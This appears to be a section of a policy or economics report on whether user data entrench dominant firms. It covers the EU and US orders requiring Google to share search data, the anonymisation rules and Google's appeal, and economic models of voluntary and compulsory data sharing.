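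Radsch (2026) argues the opposite in *Layered Data Layered Power*, saying that power comes increasingly from controlling how future data are generated and less from owning a large collection. Cursor's training method fits this view because it needs a constant supply of new responses. But Radsch's main example is Google's search monopoly, where contracts also kept rivals away from users. *Contested Ground* (2025) likewise points to earlier digital platforms, where data feedback loops could make a leader hard to displace even when a rival had a better product. Neither example shows how strong the loop is for chatbots.

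Some economists focus more on the effects of market power in AI than on how a company might gain it. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, find conditions in which market power harms displaced workers twice. Their real wages can fall when cheap AI arrives, and they lose again when its price rises. If so, even a fairly weak feedback loop could matter if it helped one company raise prices. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (2025) concludes that AI's effect on competition depends heavily on the industry and on firms' access to the inputs they need, and lists access to data among the emerging risks.

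The CMA has gone furthest in applying the feedback argument to assistants. In October 2025 it found that Google's data advantage was a barrier to rivals in general search, including AI assistants. OpenAI told the CMA that such assistants need data on what users want, and that competitors can't copy Google's advantage. Google, which like OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, replied that assistants don't need large amounts of click data and that new companies already answer rare queries without it.

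Google also described a 2022 experiment in which it cut the data for its main ranking systems to about 5% or 6% of its traffic. It said the results showed that data alone couldn't explain its lead over Bing. The CMA answered that Google would use less data if the rest were unimportant. This argument is weak because Google already has the data and might keep using them for a small gain. The CMA's better objection is that the experiment retrained only some of the ranking systems and left out other uses of data, such as deciding which web pages to collect.

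The finding concerns search data, which could help an assistant that looks things up on the web. It doesn't establish that chatbot conversations create a strong feedback loop themselves. The CMA excluded Google's Gemini assistant from its decision because the evidence on how people used it was mixed and the market was still small and changing quickly.

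## Making a dominant firm share its data

If user data help keep a dominant firm ahead, a regulator can require the firm to share them. The European Union and a US court have both ordered Google to share data from its search engine. Francis and Dewes (2026) point out in *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data* that the EU and the court both relied on the feedback argument, concluding that Google improves its results with data that no competitor can match.

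The European order comes from the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for very large platforms. Since March 2024, Article 6(11) has required Google to offer rival search engines, on fair terms, its data on queries, rankings, views and clicks, after anonymising any personal data. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act, adopted a binding decision on how Google must comply, because it thought Google's first attempt had failed.

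### What Google offered first

In March 2024, Google opened a programme to license its search data. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026) describes the programme, drawing on the Commission's full decision. Every quarter, licensees could download a file of about 30 billion rows. It showed what people had searched for, in which country and sometimes on what kind of device, and how often they had seen and clicked each result.

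Google released each quarter's search data three months after the quarter ended. The average search was already six weeks old at the end of the quarter, so it was 4.5 months old when the data came out.

To protect privacy, Google included a query in the file only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. This removes most rare queries, partly because people word the same request differently. If 29 people type "new kettle smells of plastic" and another 29 type "plastic smell from new kettle", the file contains neither, although 58 people wanted the same thing. Over 13 months, 80% to 90% of the distinct queries typed into Google each come from a single user.

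This rule and a similar one for results that few people had viewed removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries, but only 30% to 40% of searches. The percentages differ because popular queries account for so many searches. Suppose people type one query 65 times and 35 other queries once each. Dropping the 35 rare queries removes 97% of the distinct queries but only 35% of the searches.

The Commission emphasises the larger figure, which exaggerates the loss because even Google has few clicks on a query that fewer than 30 signed-in users typed in 13 months. The queries most useful to a small search engine are fairly common on Google, so many of them would have passed the rule. But clicks on one rare query can improve the results for similar ones, so losing a third of all searches could still do real harm.

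Only one company took out a licence, and it bought only a small sample. The Commission treats this as evidence that the programme didn't work, but the low demand doesn't show which part failed. A full quarter's data cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue, and contained totals and averages instead of individual searches. The privacy engineer Damien Desfontaines, who helped the Commission design its alternative, blames Google's design choices. According to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*, he thinks Google could have done much better if it had wanted to.

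### The new terms

The main principle in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* is that Google should share the data it collects to improve its own search engine, except what it must remove to protect privacy.

| | Google's programme | The Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals and averages | A record of each search |
| Clicks | Number of clicks | Also their order, time spent on results, hovering and scrolling |
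| Location | Country | Region, if enough people searched there |
| Linked searches | None | Up to three in a row |
| Frequency | Every quarter | Every day |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Price | €1.50 to €9 per thousand queries | Google's cost of sharing, plus a limited return |
| AI chatbots | Not eligible | Eligible if they search the web |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years for each recipient |

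The largest change for rare queries is in the method of anonymisation, which works like this:

1. Google removes account names, device identifiers and the time of day.
2. It splits each query into parts, such as single words, full names and addresses. It deletes the search unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each part, and also deletes unusually long queries.
3. It groups searches by region, language and type of device. If a group has fewer than 1,000 signed-in users that day, Google gives only the country, and if that group is still too small, it deletes the search.
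4. It links at most three searches by the same person, for instance when someone adds a word to the previous query.

A rival can now receive the query "new kettle smells of plastic" even if only one person has ever typed it, because many people have searched for each of its words. The rule excludes queries containing a part that few people have searched for, such as an unusual surname. According to PPC Land, this removes between 10% and 20% of distinct queries.

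Google may charge only what sharing costs it, plus a return on the money it has to invest in sharing, though the Commission lets it add a margin for very large buyers. Google had wanted to charge for the data's value to buyers, but there is no established market price. Its own estimates of the data's value, using several methods, reached as much as $20 billion to $25 billion.

A chatbot company may use the data to improve how its assistant finds web pages, but not to train a general-purpose AI model. Google argued that chatbots aren't search engines. The Commission replied that the part of a chatbot that searches the web collects, retrieves and ranks pages just as a search engine does. Google must also share some data from AI Mode, which answers searches in conversation, but the Commission has postponed the rules for Google's Gemini assistant.

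A recipient must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be a newer company with more than €50 million in investment. These conditions reduce the risk of sensitive data reaching a careless or fraudulent firm, but they exclude some genuine newcomers, which would usually gain the most from each extra search.

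Google must start sharing in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

### Google's appeal

On 29 September 2026, Google announced an appeal against the European Commission's order to share search data. It objects that it would have to share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026). It also complains that the rules don't adequately provide for users' knowledge and consent (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). The News International reports in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) that Google has asked the court to suspend the order.

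During the proceedings, Google argued that the data must be anonymous before they leave the company, and that a contract can't make up for data that still identify people. The Commission thinks technical changes can reduce the risk of identification to a low level, and contracts and audits can deal with the rest. Recipients must keep the data separate from their own, delete them after 13 months and never try to identify anyone. Independent auditors must check each recipient before it gets the data, again within six months, and then every year.

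The worst danger is that someone could link many searches by the same person. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search logs that replaced each user's name with a number. Because the number stayed the same, people could combine one user's searches for a surname, a local landscaper and a medical symptom. The new European data link no more than three closely related searches, so an attacker would have to guess which other searches came from the same person.

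The Commission's experts tested how often such guesses would succeed. For searches on similar topics in groups of 1,000, the success rate was as low as 10%, and for unrelated searches it was close to chance. For nearly identical searches, it was about 50% in groups of 5,000, but linking those searches reveals little more than one of them does alone. Google objected that the tests concentrated on searches in English from the same day.

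Google says its security team identified several people in less than two hours. The Commission answered that Google's testing lasted at least two months, involved 10 to 15 engineers and produced only hand-picked examples. That is a good reply to the idea that anyone could quickly identify large numbers of users, but it does not rule out that some users could be identified.

Google's test also used the draft rules of April 2026, which the Commission later strengthened, for instance by raising the minimum group size to 1,000 users. In TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying*, a representative of Brave, a rival search engine that might benefit from the data, also criticised the draft for not protecting users from identification. The criticism was therefore more than an excuse to avoid sharing, but it is weaker evidence against the final rules than against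 the draft.

### The American order

The European rules apply to Google because of its size, whereas the American order is a remedy for breaking the law. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to share the user data behind Glue, its log of searches and clicks, and RankEmbed, a ranking model it trains partly on search logs. Google must also provide a one-time copy of some information from its index of web pages, but it doesn't have to share advertising data. Recipients pay the marginal cost of the user data, meaning the extra cost of supplying them.

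The data go to "qualified competitors", which must meet security and privacy standards and show that they plan to compete in search. AI companies can qualify. Since the court found that Google doesn't use click data to pre-train its AI models, the data would probably help an AI company more with finding web pages than with building a language model. Competitors can also buy search results from Google for a limited time while they develop their own technology.

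Google and the government have both appealed, and the appeals court could hear the arguments from 9 December 2026.

### When rivals would share willingly

A regulator wouldn't need to order firms to share data if they gained from sharing it voluntarily. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* models firms that compete on the quality of their predictions, such as websites that recommend hotels.

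A firm with n pieces of data makes a successful recommendation with probability P(n), which the paper calls its precision. More precise firms attract more customers. In the simplest version,

market share = the firm's precision / the sum of all firms' precision,

and profit is market share times precision. Receiving data helps a firm in two ways, because it attracts more customers and sells to more of them. Giving data to a rival costs it customers.

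For example, suppose P(n) = n/(n + 100), the leader has 900 pieces of data and its rival has 100. The possible outcomes include these:

| | Leader's data | Rival's data | Leader's share | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 900 | 100 | 64% | 0.579 | 0.179 |
| Both share everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Equal gains | 1,000 | 102 | 64% | 0.584 | 0.180 |

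The leader would refuse to share everything, because its profit would fall by about a fifth. But both firms gain if the rival gives the leader all its data and gets two pieces in return. Each firm's precision then rises by 1%, so market shares stay the same and each firm makes 1% more profit.

The paper proves that some contract of this kind always exists. If no firm yet has all the data, the firms can exchange data so that every firm's precision rises by the same percentage. No firm then loses customers to the others, and they all sell more. The best of these contracts gives the largest firm all the data and the others just enough to keep up.

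A firm might try to cheat by hiding some of its data, which would leave its rivals with less. The paper proves that hiding data doesn't raise the firm's profit under the best equal-gain contract if each extra piece of data improves precision by less than the one before. That condition didn't quite hold in a test on hotel bookings from Expedia, but even when two firms hid data at once, neither could raise its profit by more than about 1.4%.

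In the same test, sharing raised profits by 8% to 68%. The gains were largest when the firms started with similar amounts of data and the prediction was difficult. In the example, two firms with 500 pieces of data each would share everything and gain 9%, compared with 1% when one firm has 900 pieces.

These contracts therefore work worst in the markets that most concern regulators. Even in the test's most unequal contest between two firms, the leader had only 62.5% of the data, far less than Google has in search. An equal-gain contract also preserves the leader's advantage by design. In the example, the rival ends up with 102 pieces of data, whereas a compulsory order could give it 1,000.

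The result also depends on better predictions increasing total sales. If two search engines served the whole market and earned money only from their shares of a fixed number of searches, one could gain only at the other's expense, so no exchange of data would benefit both.

### Why a sharing rule can leave firms with less data

A compulsory order can give rivals more data than the leader would choose to, but it can also weaken firms' reasons to collect data. Cong and Mayer (2023), in *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms*, study this problem in a model with two platforms and two periods:

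1. In the first period, the platforms set prices and decide how much to spend on collecting data. Users pick a platform.
2. In the second period, the data improve the platforms' services. The platforms set new prices, and users can switch at no cost.

Suppose the platforms are equally good and each must give the other a fraction η of its data. Only the data it keeps to itself can give a platform a lead. If users don't mind sharing their data, the amount each platform collects is proportional to 1 − η. It also receives a fraction η of its rival's data, so the amount it can use is proportional to

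(1 − η)(1 + η) = 1 − η².

The next table sets the amount without sharing at 100.

| Fraction each platform must share | Data each collects | Data each can use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 50 | 75 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

Sharing more data leaves both platforms with less of it. If they share everything, neither can get ahead by collecting data, so neither pays to collect any. Users get a worse service in the second period and lose the low first-period prices that platforms had offered to attract them and their data.

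The result is different if one platform is much better at using data. Without sharing, it builds a large lead and can charge high prices. Full sharing can reduce its market share if data are cheap to collect and users don't care too much about privacy. The stronger platform still collects some data because it gets more out of them than its rival, which collects none. Users may gain overall from lower prices, even if there are fewer data to improve the services.

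Sharing rules reduce a leader's market power, but firms still collect too little data. A market for data doesn't solve both problems either. If users own their data, they sell it to both platforms, which has much the same effect as compulsory sharing. If the platforms own the data, the stronger one buys the weaker one's data and increases its lead.

Cong and Mayer trace these problems to users acting separately. One person's data makes no noticeable difference to the quality of the service or the leader's market power, so users ignore those effects. Cong and Mayer propose a user union that represents everyone and sets the reward for supplying data, funded by a membership fee. The union pays people to supply data when the platforms are equally good, which makes collecting data cheaper for the platforms. If one platform gets too far ahead, the union charges people for supplying data, so that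 less is collected. In another version, the union would hold users' data and sell it to platforms.

In the model, a user union never makes users worse off. This is true almost by definition, because the union aims to maximise users' welfare and can always set the reward to zero. A real union would have to know how well each platform uses data and persuade a very large number of people to join. Cong and Mayer mention some small organisations that already pool people's data, but doubt that these aim to maximise users' welfare.

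Sharing data may also do less harm in search than in Cong and Mayer's model. In the model, every user already has a platform, so platforms that share everything gain nothing by improving together, whereas Google could benefit if better results led people to search more often. Cong and Mayer also assume that collecting more data takes costly investment, but Google records clicks as a by-product of running its search engine. They cite an estimate that car insurers would monitor fewer drivers if they had to publish the results, but such monitoring is a separate programme that an insurer can drop.

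The European rules make Google share its data but let its rivals keep theirs, so rivals still have some reason to collect data. Google can charge more for its data if it can show that its own use of the data doesn't cover the cost of collecting them. This exception addresses Google's weaker incentive to collect data it must share, though Google is unlikely to need it while search advertising is so profitable.

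### What the European scheme could show

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) expect sharing to help rivals overcome barriers from scale and network effects. Earlier models and evidence suggest various outcomes:

| Source | Prediction if Google keeps sharing its data |
|---|---|
| Halaburda and colleagues | The market stops tipping, although a single transfer could merely change the winner |
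| Prüfer and Schottmüller | Both Google and its rivals improve their products more |
| Hagiu and Wright | Rivals compete less hard for users while they wait for the data |
| Jagadeesan and colleagues | If sharing is mutual, each firm leaves more experiments to the others |
| Cong and Mayer | Firms invest less in collecting data |
| Klein and colleagues | Small search engines improve most on rare queries |
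| Allcott and colleagues | Bing's results improve slightly, and its market share hardly changes |

Some of these predictions are compatible, since a small search engine could answer rare queries much better without many people noticing. To test this, researchers would need both independent ratings of each recipient's results and its market share. If ratings rose and market share didn't, defaults and habits would be a more likely obstacle to growth than a lack of data.

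Search engines will also improve for other reasons, such as better AI models. Researchers could use the privacy rule to separate these improvements from the effect of Google's data. Google deletes a query if 50 or fewer signed-in users have searched for one of its words, but can share it if 51 have. Queries just above and just below this limit should otherwise be very similar. If a recipient's results improve more for those just above it, the shared data are probably the cause. The comparison could understate the benefit, because a search engine may also use what it learns from shared queries to improve its results for queries below the limit.

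Researchers could test whether sharing weakens incentives by measuring how much recipients spend on their own search technology and how often they try new ways of ranking results. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model predicts more innovation, but if recipients free-ride, they would run fewer experiments. Researchers could also check whether Google starts recording less about each search in Europe than elsewhere. This comparison might miss a fall in data collection if Google used the same system worldwide.

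The five-year limit will provide another test. If a recipient's results get worse quickly after it loses access to new data, it still depends on fresh clicks from Google. If they stay good, it has either built technology that doesn't need those clicks or gained enough users to replace them.
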